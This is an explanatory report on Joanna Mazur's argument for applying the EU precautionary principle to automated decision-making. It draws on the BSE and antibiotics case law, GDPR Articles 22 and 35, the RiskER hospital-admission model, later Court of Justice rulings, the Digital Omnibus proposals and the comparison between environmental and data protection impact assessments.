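# Joanna Mazur on the precautionary principle and automated decision-making in EU law

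## The precautionary principle in EU law and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions

Under the precautionary principle in European Union (EU) law, public authorities may take protective measures before anyone has fully established whether a risk exists or how large it is. The principle entered EU law in 1992 as part of environmental policy, and the EU courts later applied it to public health. In *Automated Decision-Making and the Precautionary Principle in EU Law* (2019), Joanna Mazur, then a doctoral candidate in law at the University of Warsaw, asked whether it could also help to regulate automated decision-making. This is the use of software, with or without machine learning, to make decisions about people. Her proposal combines the law on precaution with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. In her view, the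 two are connected by scientific uncertainty, in which the available evidence cannot settle whether, or how badly, something will cause harm.

### From the environment to public health

Some European states, particularly Germany, took precautionary approaches in their own law before the EU did. In 1992 governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro adopted a declaration on the environment. Under its Principle 15, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In the Maastricht Treaty of the same year, the member states agreed that the environmental policy of the European Community, the EU's forerunner, must be based on the precautionary principle. That rule is now in Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The treaty does not define the principle and mentions it only in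 connection with the environment, so judges have mostly determined its meaning and reach.

Judges had allowed precautionary measures for years. Federico Ferri, in the Nordic Journal of European Law (2025), cites a 1981 case in which the European Court of Justice accepted a Dutch ban on an antibiotic used to preserve cheese, although research had not settled whether it was harmful. In that case and several similar ones, a national government was restricting trade in a field without common European rules. In a later case about British beef, the Court let the Community's own institutions act on the same basis, and on a far larger scale.

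Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") destroys the brains of cattle. The United Kingdom detected its first cases in 1986. According to the European Court of Justice in *United Kingdom v Commission* (1998), scientists thought the disease probably came from cattle feed containing protein from sheep with scrapie, a related disease. Nobody could detect BSE in living cattle until several years after infection. The British government banned the feed in 1988 and the most suspect offal in 1989.

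Then, on 20 March 1996, the government's scientific advisers reported ten cases of a variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease, in people under 42. They had no direct evidence of a link with BSE, but they considered exposure to BSE before the offal ban "the most likely explanation at present". Two days later the Community's veterinary committee concluded that the data could not prove that BSE passed to humans. Nobody could rule out that cows infected their calves, and one committee member pointed out that the reassuring evidence on muscle meat came from only nine cattle.

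On 27 March the European Commission banned the United Kingdom from exporting live cattle, semen, embryos, beef, meat-and-bone meal and other cattle products to any country. The Independent reported that before the ban Britain had exported beef worth more than £520 million a year and over 400,000 live calves. The Commission presented the ban as a temporary emergency measure, required Britain to report on its progress every two weeks, and promised to review the decision once scientists had studied the new information.

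The British government sued to have the ban annulled. The National Farmers' Union challenged it in the English High Court, which asked the European Court of Justice to rule on its validity in *The Queen v Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1998). The Court of Justice rejected both challenges on 5 May 1998, for largely the same reasons.

The government mainly argued that the cattle were no more dangerous than before. The disease was ten years old, controls were in place, cases were falling, and the human infections probably dated from before the controls. The European Court of Justice replied that the state of knowledge had changed. A link between BSE and the human disease "had ceased to be a theoretical hypothesis and had become a possibility", and that was enough to reopen the matter. The judges held that where the existence or extent of a risk to human health is uncertain, the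 institutions need not wait "until the reality and seriousness of those risks become fully apparent". Later courts have repeated this formula many times. The judges relied on the treaty's article on the environment, which lists protecting human health among its aims. They did not name the precautionary principle, but most commentators consider it implicit in their reasoning.

The ban also had to be proportionate, meaning suitable and necessary for its purpose, no more onerous than the alternatives, and not excessive relative to its aim. In agricultural policy, however, the Court asks only whether a measure is manifestly inappropriate, and the ban survived largely because of this lenient test. The Court accepted the ban on calves because Britain had no system for tagging cattle and tracking their movements, so nobody could be sure that a calf's mother was healthy. On meat, it noted that unannounced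 inspections from May 1995 had found a significant proportion of slaughterhouses breaking the rules. The Commission later lifted the ban on semen after a scientific opinion, but the Court considered what scientists knew in March 1996, when they could not yet rule out transmission from parent to calf. The British government had proposed narrower measures, such as a Community-wide ban on the riskiest tissues, but the Court did not require the Commission to choose them, given the urgency and the seriousness of the risk.

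### The limits set in the antibiotics cases

The beef ban was based on a known disease, a plausible route of infection and ten patients. A harder case followed, in which the harm to humans was more remote. In December 1998 the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, withdrew permission to use four antibiotics as growth promoters in animal feed. It feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant, that the resistance would spread to humans, and that doctors would lose medicines they needed. Nobody had proved that link. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, and Alpharma, the largest European supplier of bacitracin zinc, asked the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) to annul the ban.

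Alpharma's case produced two decisions, three years apart, that are easy to confuse. In the first, an order of 30 June 1999, the court's president refused to suspend the ban while the case was pending. According to the Court of First Instance's press release *Economic interests cannot outweigh the need to protect public health* (1999), the president found that the companies had not shown serious and irreparable damage, and gave public health precedence over their economic interests. The president left open when authorities may act as a precaution, because that question needed a fuller examination than interim proceedings allow. Mazur cites this order for the statement that public health should "undoubtedly be given greater weight than economic considerations". The judges addressed how much evidence of a risk an authority needs before public health takes precedence only in their final judgment.

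In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance repeated the formula from the beef cases and added a minimum standard of evidence. An authority may not act on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". It does not need conclusive proof, but the scientific data available at the time must adequately support the existence of the risk. The court refused to set a lower standard because science can never show that an antibiotic in feed carries no present or future risk, so an authority free to act on hypothetical risks could ban any additive it liked.

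An authority must obtain a scientific assessment before it takes a precautionary measure. Experts estimate how likely and how serious the harm would be, and their advice must meet standards of excellence, independence and transparency. The authority then decides what level of risk society should not accept, and may consider whether the effects would be severe, lasting, irreversible or delayed. If the data are insufficient for a full assessment, the authority may still act, at very short notice if necessary, provided the assessment is as thorough as the circumstances permit.

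The Pfizer judgment, delivered on the same day, gives an idea of how demanding this is in practice. Olivier Segnana (2002) sets out the facts in *The Precautionary Principle*. Denmark had banned virginiamycin domestically, but the Community's scientific committee for animal nutrition found that the Danish data did not justify the ban and that there was no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. Denmark then produced a new study on live rats. The committee replied only that the study contained no new information, and the Council went ahead with a ban. The court upheld the Council's decision. It held that the committee's role was to advise, and that an institution rejecting such advice must give reasons of a comparable scientific level. The judges were satisfied that the institutions knew enough to do so. Pfizer also argued that the medicines at stake were little used in humans. The judges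 answered that resistance is virtually irreversible and that the Council was entitled to keep medicines effective for later use.

The institutions had not asked the committee for an opinion on bacitracin zinc. The judges also accepted this, according to the court's press release, which Times Higher Education reprinted as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), because enough was already clear about other antibiotics of the same class. Both companies lost. Segnana finds the approach somewhat lenient but defends it, because deciding which uncertain risks a society should run is a political task for which scientists have no democratic mandate. An authority still needs more than a worry to meet the requirement of a scientific basis, but if it has a respectable body of contested evidence, it has wide freedom in what it concludes.

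### The Commission's guidelines and the disputes that remain

Between the beef and antibiotics judgments, the European Commission set out its own understanding of the principle in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). One reason, Ferri explains, was that the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization had ruled in 1998 against the Community's ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The Communication was meant partly to reassure trading partners. In a summary published as CORDIS's *Communication on precautionary principle now adopted*, the Commission said the guidelines would guard against use of the principle as "a disguised form of protectionism".

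Two things together trigger the principle under the Communication. A preliminary scientific evaluation must give reasonable grounds for concern that something may have dangerous effects on the environment or on human, animal or plant health, effects at odds with the level of protection the Community has chosen. And the scientific evidence must be insufficient, inconclusive or uncertain, so that a full evaluation of the risk is impossible. The Communication also contains a four-step procedure for reaching a decision. If the decision is to act, the measure has to meet six conditions:

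- It must be proportional to the chosen level of protection.
- It must not discriminate. The beef ban passed a similar test, although it hit one country alone, because almost all BSE cases had occurred there.
- It must be consistent with measures already taken in similar situations.
- It must rest on an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, including an economic analysis where that is appropriate and feasible.
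- It must be open to review as new scientific data arrive.
- It must be capable of assigning responsibility for producing the evidence that a fuller risk assessment needs. Under a system of prior authorisation, for instance, a manufacturer has to supply data before selling a product.

The Communication is guidance, not legislation, but it has some legal force. In *Alpharma*, the Court of First Instance confirmed that institutions may set themselves guidelines of this kind and that the courts will check whether they have followed them. The Communication is addressed to public authorities and does not directly oblige private companies to assess their own products or software.

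The Commission expected others to build on the document, but according to Ferri, the institutions have done little to improve on it. Precaution is now a general principle of EU law, and governments relied on it during the COVID-19 pandemic, yet Ferri still finds it uncertain how the principle is defined, what it covers, how it applies and how far courts can enforce it. In the older hormones dispute, the United States and Canada argued that precaution is already part of the scientific assessment of a risk, while the Community placed it in the later, political decision about how to respond.

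The principle permits an authority to protect people, but it is less clear whether it can ever compel one to. In the beef and antibiotics cases, the institutions were defending strict measures. Challengers who think a measure is too weak have had mixed results. In 2007 Sweden persuaded the Court of First Instance to annul the Community's approval of the herbicide paraquat. But in *Blaise* (2019), a case about the EU's pesticide rules that arose from a protest against glyphosate, the Court of Justice looked only for a manifest error by the legislature and found none. This limited review, which also protected the ban on British beef, makes it hard to force an unwilling authority to act.

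### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR gives rights to the data subject, the person whom personal data describe, and imposes duties on organisations. Most of these duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A supervisory authority in each member state enforces the duties.

Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to inform people unprompted. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person concerned, and the controller must inform them at that moment. Article 14 applies when the data come from somewhere else, and normally gives the controller a month at most. Article 15 lets people request information, so they can use it after a decision as well as before. All three articles require a controller that makes automated decisions covered by Article 22 to disclose that fact, "meaningful information about the logic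 involved", and the significance and likely consequences for the person.

Under Article 22, a controller may not subject someone to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives the example of an online credit application refused by software alone. Such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the controller relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The meaning of several of these terms, including "solely", is disputed.

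Under Article 35 the controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it starts any processing likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The article specifically requires one for any systematic and extensive evaluation of people that is based on automated processing and leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. This provision omits the word "solely", so the duty can also cover systems whose output a human official signs off. Supervisory authorities publish lists of other kinds of processing that need an assessment. The controller must seek the views of data subjects only "where appropriate", and, as Mazur notes, it does not have to publish the result. If the assessment shows a high risk that the controller cannot reduce, Article 36 requires it to consult the supervisory authority before going ahead.

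## Mazur's 2019 argument for precaution in automated decision-making

Joanna Mazur's article appeared on 31 December 2019, while she was writing a doctoral thesis on the related question of whether programs for automated decision-making count as public information in European law. She received the doctorate in 2021. She is now an assistant professor in the University of Warsaw's Faculty of Management, according to *Joanna Mazur*, her profile at the university's Digital Economy Lab (DELab UW).

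Mazur hypothesizes that the precautionary principle can support regulation of the "digital environment" when regulators face unknown problems and lack scientific evidence. The term refers to the data-driven surroundings in which people live, which she treats as comparable to the natural environment. She uses doctrinal legal analysis, working out what follows from legislation, judgments, official guidance and other scholars' work. She gathers no data on how automated systems behave, so she can show what the law permits or suggests, but not how dangerous any system is. The objections below are this report's own analysis, and none comes from a published reply to her.

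### Three gaps in the GDPR

Mazur starts from the uncertain state of the GDPR in 2019. She found no case law on the practical effect of Article 22, whose terms were in dispute. Scholars also disagreed about the duty to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had argued in 2017 that it created no right to an explanation, while Selbst and Powles, among others, thought that it did. Mazur also asks what, in practice, the controller must tell people about the logic, and what happens if the controller does not understand it either.

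Some scholars she cites thought courts and supervisory authorities could solve much of this by interpreting the vague terms in light of human rights. Malgieri and Comandé, for instance, suggested that a "legal effect" could include any limitation of a right such as the right to health. Mazur agrees that broad interpretations would help, but identifies three problems they would not solve.

A controller may make a fully automated decision about someone who has explicitly consented, even if the results are hard to predict and could do harm. Such consent offers little protection, because people cannot weigh consequences that the controller cannot foresee.

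The GDPR also does not address effects on communities and whole societies. Article 22 applies to a decision that significantly affects a particular person. If software steered public money slightly away from one district every year, the district could lose a great deal without any resident ever receiving a decision that the article covers.

Finally, the rules on automated decisions do not address unforeseeability itself. Mazur explains that results can depart from the designers' intentions because of the data, because of how a tool interacts with the data it learns from, or because nobody understands exactly how it interprets the data. Organisations are partly responsible for this, because they automate to get better results than people would achieve, which requires leaving the software some freedom.

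### The comparison with environmental law

Mazur then compares automated decisions, especially those that use machine learning, with projects that alter the natural environment. She argues that the consequences of both may be severe, hard to foresee, and felt by whole communities. Lawmakers responded to such uncertainty about the natural environment with the precautionary principle, so she asks whether it could also be used in the digital environment.

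Mazur supports the comparison with two tools that the GDPR shares with environmental law, the right to information and impact assessment. Under the right to information, she includes the rights in Articles 13 to 15 and the information people must receive before they can give valid consent. She also includes Article 34, which requires a controller to tell people about a data breach likely to put them at high risk, and Article 20, which lets people obtain their data in a reusable form and move to a competitor. Together these rights cover the whole period from before a controller collects the data until after it makes a decision. De Hert and Binns had already pointed out the environmental origin of impact assessment.

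This shows the comparison has been useful to legislators, but it is weak evidence that the two kinds of uncertainty are alike, because neither tool depends on scientific uncertainty. For example, a company must report a serious data breach even if everyone knows exactly what harm it will do.

The information rights also differ. A 2003 EU directive lets anyone ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, while the GDPR mostly gives people information about the processing of their own data. Mazur acknowledges some of these limits, noting for example that the right to move data does not reveal what a controller has inferred from them. Such individual rights do little about effects on groups, the second gap she identifies.

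### The route through public health

Mazur does not use this comparison to transfer the precautionary principle directly. She considers whether the law could protect features of the digital environment as it protects wildlife, for example network neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. She concludes that this "seems too far reaching" and would need a more philosophical treatment.

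She relies instead on court rulings that extended the principle to public health, such as the beef cases. She asks whether the threat from an automated system differs from that of a harmful substance, if precaution puts health before economic gain and nobody can foresee what the system will do. She concludes that it "might be possible" to apply the principle where automated decisions pose a serious risk to public health, or where they are highly unpredictable and form part of health policy.

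The second condition is hard to reconcile with the case law. Unpredictability means that evidence is missing, so it cannot by itself meet the standard set in *Alpharma*. An authority could not restrict a hospital's software merely because nobody could explain its results. It would also need evidence, such as a study in which the software had overlooked seriously ill patients. Mazur does not discuss how much evidence an authority would need.

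### RiskER

Mazur's example of a system relevant to public health is RiskER, which predicts hospital admissions in the northern Italian region of Emilia-Romagna. She does not question its usefulness, but she wants careful scrutiny of possible "side effects", such as whether criteria like ethnicity or gender make the predictions less accurate.

The regional health agency built RiskER to find people who need help before they end up in hospital, so that doctors can offer them individual care. Morsillo, Nobilio and Moro (2018) explain how it works in *Stratificazione della popolazione in relazione al rischio di ospedalizzazione per cause prevenibili*. The model estimates each person's risk, over the following year, of dying from any cause or entering hospital with a problem that better care might have prevented. The agency counts about 1,500 diagnoses as such problems. The model covers almost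 four million residents aged 14 or over. It uses their age, sex, diagnoses, hospital stays, emergency visits and medicines, and whether they live in the plains, hills or mountains. For health services and medicines, it also uses records from the previous five years.

The agency used logistic regression, a long-established statistical method that gives each factor a fixed weight. It fitted 16 separate models for groups defined by age and sex, with about 150 factors. It calculated the weights from what happened to 3.7 million residents in 2014, then tested them by comparing their predictions for 2015 with what happened that year. An earlier version, developed with Jefferson University in Philadelphia, had scored 0.856 on a standard measure of how well a model separates people who go on to have the event from those who do not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and researchers generally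 regard 0.8 as good.

The inputs include sex but not ethnicity. Fitting separate models for men and women should, if anything, make the predictions more accurate. The omission of income is more worrying. Morsillo and colleagues cite a study in Bologna which found that people with low incomes or in deprived areas had a higher risk of emergency admission or death, independently of other factors. The agency intended to add social and economic data later. Without them, the model probably underestimates the risk for poorer residents, who may then miss an offer of care. Many of the inputs also record contact with the health service, so the model has little data on people who rarely see a doctor.

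RiskER therefore shows how software could plausibly damage health, but it is a poor example of unforeseeable software because its method is simple, the agency's report lists the weights in an annex, and the agency can check the predictions against events every year.

The score does not decide everything. In *A proactive and multidisciplinary approach to community-based care for frailty*, Botturi describes its use at a community health centre in Forlimpopoli between 2016 and 2019. A general practitioner and a nurse examined the profiles of people at high risk, and the staff then assessed the needs of those who were eligible for help. This kind of review can catch a false alarm, but it is much less likely to find someone the model wrongly rated as low risk, because nobody is looking at that person's file.

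It is also unclear what precaution would require. Suspending RiskER because it might overlook poorer patients would also end the early help that other patients receive. Unlike in the beef and antibiotics cases, both options carry health risks, so a rule that puts health before economic interests cannot decide between them. The Commission's 2000 guidelines are more helpful because they require an authority to examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting.

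### Opaque software and untested substances

Mazur's comparison treats opacity in software as a form of scientific uncertainty. But not knowing how something works is different from not knowing whether it does harm. Doctors could see aspirin's effects, so they prescribed it for some seventy years before anyone explained its main mechanism. Conversely, anyone who reads RiskER's weights knows how it calculates a score, but not what happens to the people it overlooks.

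Jenna Burrell, whose 2016 article Mazur cites, distinguishes opacity caused by deliberate secrecy, by a lack of technical knowledge among the people affected, and by the complexity of machine learning itself. A regulator can order a company to disclose a secret method, and someone can explain a method to people who lack the training to follow it. These first two kinds of opacity don't reflect a gap in science, because somebody already knows how the method works.

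The complexity of machine learning comes closer to a real gap in knowledge. Even so, investigators can often learn about a program faster than toxicologists can learn about a substance, because they can run it on thousands of old cases, change one detail at a time and compare the results. With BSE, scientists had to wait years for signs of infection. Once tests have established how often a program makes mistakes, and for whom, the risk is known and the regulator does not need the precautionary principle to limit it.

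The comparison is much stronger for effects that appear only after an organisation starts using a system. Staff may begin to trust a score more than their own judgement, patients may change their behaviour, and the system may learn from data shaped by its own earlier results. Tests on old records reveal little of this, and the harm may build up slowly across a large population. Mazur's point about tools interacting with their data applies to these effects, which involve real scientific uncertainty of the kind for which the courts have allowed precaution. Her argument would be more persuasive if it rested on uncertain effects and treated opacity as only one possible source of the uncertainty.

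### What the health route leaves out

Mazur opens her article with the use of automated decisions in areas such as access to justice and public services. Her argument from public health mostly does not cover these uses, because software that helps decide who gets bail or who loses a welfare payment can do serious harm without endangering public health in any sense the courts have recognised.

Someone could argue for a broader idea of health, since losing an income can make people ill. Almost any important public decision would then qualify, and an authority would still need scientific data to connect the software with the illness. The boundaries would also be odd, because the same program might fall under the principle when a city used it to allocate home nursing but not social housing, even though it would be just as hard to predict in both cases.

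Even within health care, Mazur does not explain which authority would take a precautionary measure against a system such as RiskER, or under what legislation. The precautionary principle influences how an authority uses its powers but does not create new ones. The Community's institutions already had powers over beef and feed additives, which were goods traded across borders. RiskER, however, is a tool for organising health services, and Article 168(7) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to respect the member states' responsibility for organising them. Mazur's other proposal, to use the principle as a guide for DPIAs, largely avoids these problems because the GDPR already requires the assessments in every sector.

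### Article 22 since 2019

The argument for adding precaution to data protection law also depends on how much that law already covers. The Court of Justice has since provided some of the case law that Mazur found missing.

*SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, concerned a loan applicant whom a bank had refused after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

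The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in people's protection, because the lender would not have the information to explain the score. They also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the affected person does not invoke it.

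The ruling makes it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve the software's result. It could matter for a system like RiskER if staff relied heavily on the score to choose whom to help. But the case concerned contracts, and a court would also have to find that missing an offer of care affected someone as significantly as a legal decision would.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice answered much of Mazur's first question about explanations. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that people can require the controller to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every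 step is not enough. The controller might, for instance, tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result. A controller that wants to protect a trade secret must submit the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

These judgments strengthen the position of individuals but leave most of the problems Mazur identified unresolved. A controller can still rely on explicit consent for a decision with unpredictable results, although more decisions now need such a justification. Effects on groups remain largely outside the rules on automated decisions, because both cases concern a controller's duties to a particular person. There has been some progress on unforeseeability, since a controller that does not fully understand its model can still vary the inputs and report how the result changes. This partly answers Mazur's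 second question, but explaining a past decision does little to help predict what the system will do in the future.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The Commission's version would state when fully automated decisions are allowed, instead of prohibiting them with exceptions. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

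National governments objected to the new structure, and by March 2026 they appeared to have dropped it from their first draft. EDRi welcomed this change in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April, the Council of the EU confirmed in *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note for the governments' negotiators, that the governments' compromise kept the prohibition with limited exceptions.

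They did, however, keep a change to the exception for contracts. Under a recital in the draft of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a controller would not have to show that only software could make a decision for the automated decision to be "necessary" for a contract. A bank, for example, could let software alone decide on loans even if its staff could make those decisions. If this wording becomes law, controllers will find it easier to make fully automated decisions without asking for consent, and Mazur's concern about harmful processing on a permitted legal basis will become more pressing.

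The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament expects to reach its own only in February, after which negotiations can begin, Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). EU leaders had wanted a deal by the end of 2026. For its *Ranking* (2026), the privacy organisation noyb examined more than 1,000 proposed amendments to the data protection and online privacy rules. A coalition of civil society groups, trade unions, academics and companies is still campaigning against the package. In a statement of 19 November, published as LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), the coalition argued that the package would considerably weaken data protection and make the law less certain. The original Article 22 continues to apply until Parliament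 and the governments agree.

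## Impact assessments as the place to apply precaution

Mazur's more practical proposal is to let the precautionary principle guide how controllers carry out a DPIA. This would cover far more automated decisions than the public health route, because the DPIA duty applies in every sector. Mazur compares the GDPR's provisions on the DPIA with the procedure in the Commission's 2000 Communication to see what the GDPR lacks.

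### The four steps

The legal scholar Elizabeth Fisher summarised the Communication's procedure in 2002 as four steps, which Mazur adopts:

1. A risk assessment reveals a possible harm and a lack of scientific evidence about it.
2. Political decision-makers choose whether to act, depending on the level of risk they consider acceptable.
3. In a transparent and inclusive process, the authority assesses the consequences of different forms of action and of inaction.
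4. The authority decides which measures to take.

In this sequence, precaution begins only after the scientists have finished. Nicolas de Sadeleer, a Belgian scholar of environmental law, objected in 2006 that nothing in the law confines precaution to the later steps. He thought that assessors should also apply it if they want to deal properly with uncertainty and ignorance. His point matters because assessors make choices that affect the result. If a test of medical software includes few people who rarely see a doctor, the assessors can report either that they found no sign of extra errors in this group or that they do not know whether there are any. An authority that reads only that no sign was found may see no reason to act.

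Mazur leaves this disagreement open and uses it to find two places in the GDPR where precaution could apply. De Sadeleer's view leads her to Article 25, on data protection by design. Under this article, a controller must build safeguards into its processing from the moment it decides how to process the data, which is the earliest point at which the GDPR could require precaution. However, Mazur doubts that current law supports applying the principle during software development, and she offers Article 25 only as a starting point for discussion. Another difficulty is that the article binds the controller, but a different company often writes the software.

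Mazur follows the Communication's four steps and finds three of them in the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). A controller must carry out a DPIA when processing is likely to result in a high risk, so she considers the first step complete. The assessment must come before the processing starts, which implies a decision about whether to go ahead. The controller must also describe the measures it will take. The missing step is a transparent and inclusive comparison of action and inaction, which Articles 35 and 36 do not require.

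### A hospital predictor in four steps

Mazur's case of RiskER, the Italian model that predicts hospital admissions, can show what the full procedure would involve, though she does not work through an example herself. Suppose another region plans a similar model.

The regional health agency first runs the model on old records and measures how often it misses people who later went into hospital. The overall results are good. But the records contain no information on income, so the agency cannot tell whether the model misses poorer residents more often. It also cannot tell whether doctors will pay less attention to patients with low scores. It lists these unknowns alongside the error rates.

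The agency then has to decide whether it can accept them. It concludes that the model could help many people, but that the unknowns are serious enough to call for safeguards.

Next, the agency considers whether to leave doctors to identify frail patients as they do now, introduce the model everywhere, add data on income, or try the model in one district. Doing nothing also has risks, because some frail patients will go unidentified and end up in hospital. The agency publishes the comparison and invites comments from doctors, patients and residents. Some residents may not want the agency to know their income, even if that information would make the model fairer, and statisticians working alone could easily overlook this objection.

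Finally, the agency chooses a one-year trial in one district. Doctors there can add patients whom the model has missed, and nurses visit a random sample of people with low scores to find out how many need help. The agency reviews the model when the results arrive.

Under the current GDPR, the agency would have to assess the risks and plan safeguards, but it would not have to consider alternatives to the model it already wanted, consult the public or publish anything.

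### What the comparison with a DPIA leaves out

The match is looser than Mazur suggests, even for the steps she considers complete. The Communication applies only when the evidence is insufficient, whereas a likely high risk is enough to require a DPIA, even when it is well understood. A bank that knows exactly how often its software wrongly refuses loans still needs a DPIA. But a controller that barely understands its software may decide that a high risk is not "likely" and skip the assessment.

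Two rules reduce this problem. Article 35 always requires a DPIA for systematic automated evaluations that significantly affect people, even if the controller thinks the evaluations are safe. And in guidelines that Mazur cites, the EU's data protection authorities treat innovative technology as one of nine warning signs, because its personal and social consequences may be unknown. But the GDPR does not require a controller carrying out a DPIA to record what it does not know. Adding that duty would be a small change, and would bring the DPIA closer to the precautionary principle than public consultation alone would.

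A more fundamental difference is who decides what risk is acceptable. Public institutions made this political choice in the beef and antibiotics cases, but in a DPIA the controller makes it, and the controller may be a company that will profit from going ahead. A regional health agency at least has a public mandate, but it is still judging its own project. Under Article 36, the supervisory authority can give advice and even ban the processing, but a controller whose own assessment is optimistic does not have to consult it.

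Mazur is mostly right about the missing comparison, although Article 35 does require the controller to assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. The controller would find it difficult to do this honestly without asking whether less intrusive processing would achieve the same purpose. That question is narrower than the one in the Communication because it leaves out the harm that might follow from doing nothing. It also gives no one outside the organisation a chance to answer.

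### Mazur's remedies

Mazur suggests several improvements, most of which she thinks are possible under existing law. Member states could create expert bodies to support supervisory authorities when a controller consults them. These bodies could work with academics and non-governmental organisations (NGOs), which might draw more attention to the ethics of automated decisions. NGOs should also receive more information about DPIAs. The consultation could also cover alternatives to the planned system, as in an environmental impact assessment (EIA), which EU law requires before authorities approve certain projects that may harm the environment.

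The expert bodies would be easy to set up, but they would see only the cases that controllers bring to the authority, so they would miss controllers that had underestimated their risks. Giving NGOs information about the other DPIAs would do more to expose such mistakes.

Following Fisher, Mazur adds that precautionary measures need not be regulation and can include research programmes. She argues that her proposal may therefore not hold back innovation. In the hospital example, a government could fund a study of the patients the model misses. Those patients would remain at risk during the study, so research alone is better suited to cases where the possible harm is minor or reversible.

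### The 2021 comparison with environmental impact assessment

Mazur developed these ideas further with Magdalena Słok-Wódkowska, an associate professor of law at the University of Warsaw, in *Regulating the digital environment* (2021). They argue that general principles need detailed rules to have much effect. They draw on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between rules, which people either follow or break, and principles, which people can follow to a greater or lesser extent. Environmental lawmakers spent decades turning the precautionary principle into specific duties, such as those in an EIA, and Słok-Wódkowska and Mazur want data protection lawmakers to do the same.

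They want to strengthen data minimisation, the principle that a controller may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. They consider it similar to precaution because both aim to prevent harm. But minimisation applies even when the harm is well understood, so scientific uncertainty, which was central to the 2019 article, plays little part in the argument. The two principles can also conflict. A health agency that leaves out income to minimise its data will find it harder to tell whether its model fails poor patients.

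Their practical demands do not depend on this analogy, because outsiders cannot check a secret assessment however certain the risk is. They compare the two procedures at five stages:

| Stage | EIA | DPIA |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | An EU list sets out projects that always need an assessment, and member states decide on a further list. | The GDPR names three kinds of processing, and national authorities add their own lists. |
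| Alternatives | The developer must describe the reasonable alternatives it studied and explain its choice. | The GDPR does not explicitly require a study of alternatives. |
| Notification and consultation | The public receives information about the project, and the authority consults other public bodies. | The controller need not publish anything, and consults the supervisory authority only in some cases. |
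| Public participation | The public concerned can comment before the authority decides. | The controller asks for data subjects' views "where appropriate", subject to commercial and other interests. |
| Final decision | A public authority grants or refuses consent. | The controller decides. |

The EIA gained some of these features over time. The first directive, in 1985, already let the public comment, but it required an outline of the main alternatives only "where appropriate". Lawmakers later removed that qualification. The same phrase now limits the consultation of data subjects under the GDPR. Słok-Wódkowska and Mazur see this history as a model for the DPIA. They also doubt that a controller can show it is using only the data it needs if it never compares its plan with an alternative.

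EIAs and DPIAs differ most in who takes the final decision. After an EIA, an authority can still approve a damaging project, but it must take the assessment and the public's comments into account. Extending this system to every DPIA would be difficult because environmental authorities deal with a limited number of large projects, such as motorways and power stations, while organisations of all sizes carry out DPIAs, often for software that changes every few weeks. Prior approval would be more realistic for a few systems with especially serious or widespread effects.

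The two scholars leave out monitoring after a project begins because they find nothing comparable in data protection law. The omission is significant because the case for precaution is strongest for effects that appear only once people use a system. Article 35(11) of the GDPR does provide a basic version of such monitoring. It requires the controller, where necessary, to review whether its processing still follows the DPIA, at least when the risk changes. But a controller that does not collect evidence about the effects may never notice that the risk has changed, so a duty to monitor them would be useful.

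### The Aarhus Convention

Much of the public's role in an EIA comes from the Aarhus Convention, a United Nations treaty of 1998 to which the EU is a party. The convention has three pillars:

- **Access to information.** People can request environmental information from public authorities, which must publish some of it without waiting for a request. Authorities may refuse only for specified reasons, which they must interpret narrowly.
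- **Public participation.** Authorities must inform people about certain projects, plans and draft laws, and let them comment.
- **Access to justice.** People can challenge decisions in court. Without this pillar, Słok-Wódkowska and Mazur argue, the rights to information and participation would have little force.

Courts often hear only people whose own rights or interests are at stake, which makes it hard to defend a forest or river that belongs to nobody in particular. The convention therefore treats environmental NGOs that meet the requirements of national law as part of the "public concerned", so they can go to court without finding an individual victim to represent.

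Under Article 80 of the GDPR, by contrast, an NGO can complain only on behalf of a data subject who has authorised it, unless a member state chooses to let NGOs act without authorisation. Słok-Wódkowska and Mazur want the law to recognise NGOs as a "public concerned" in data protection too. An NGO could then challenge a system as a whole without proving that the system had harmed a particular person, which would respond to Mazur's earlier criticism that the GDPR neglects effects on groups.

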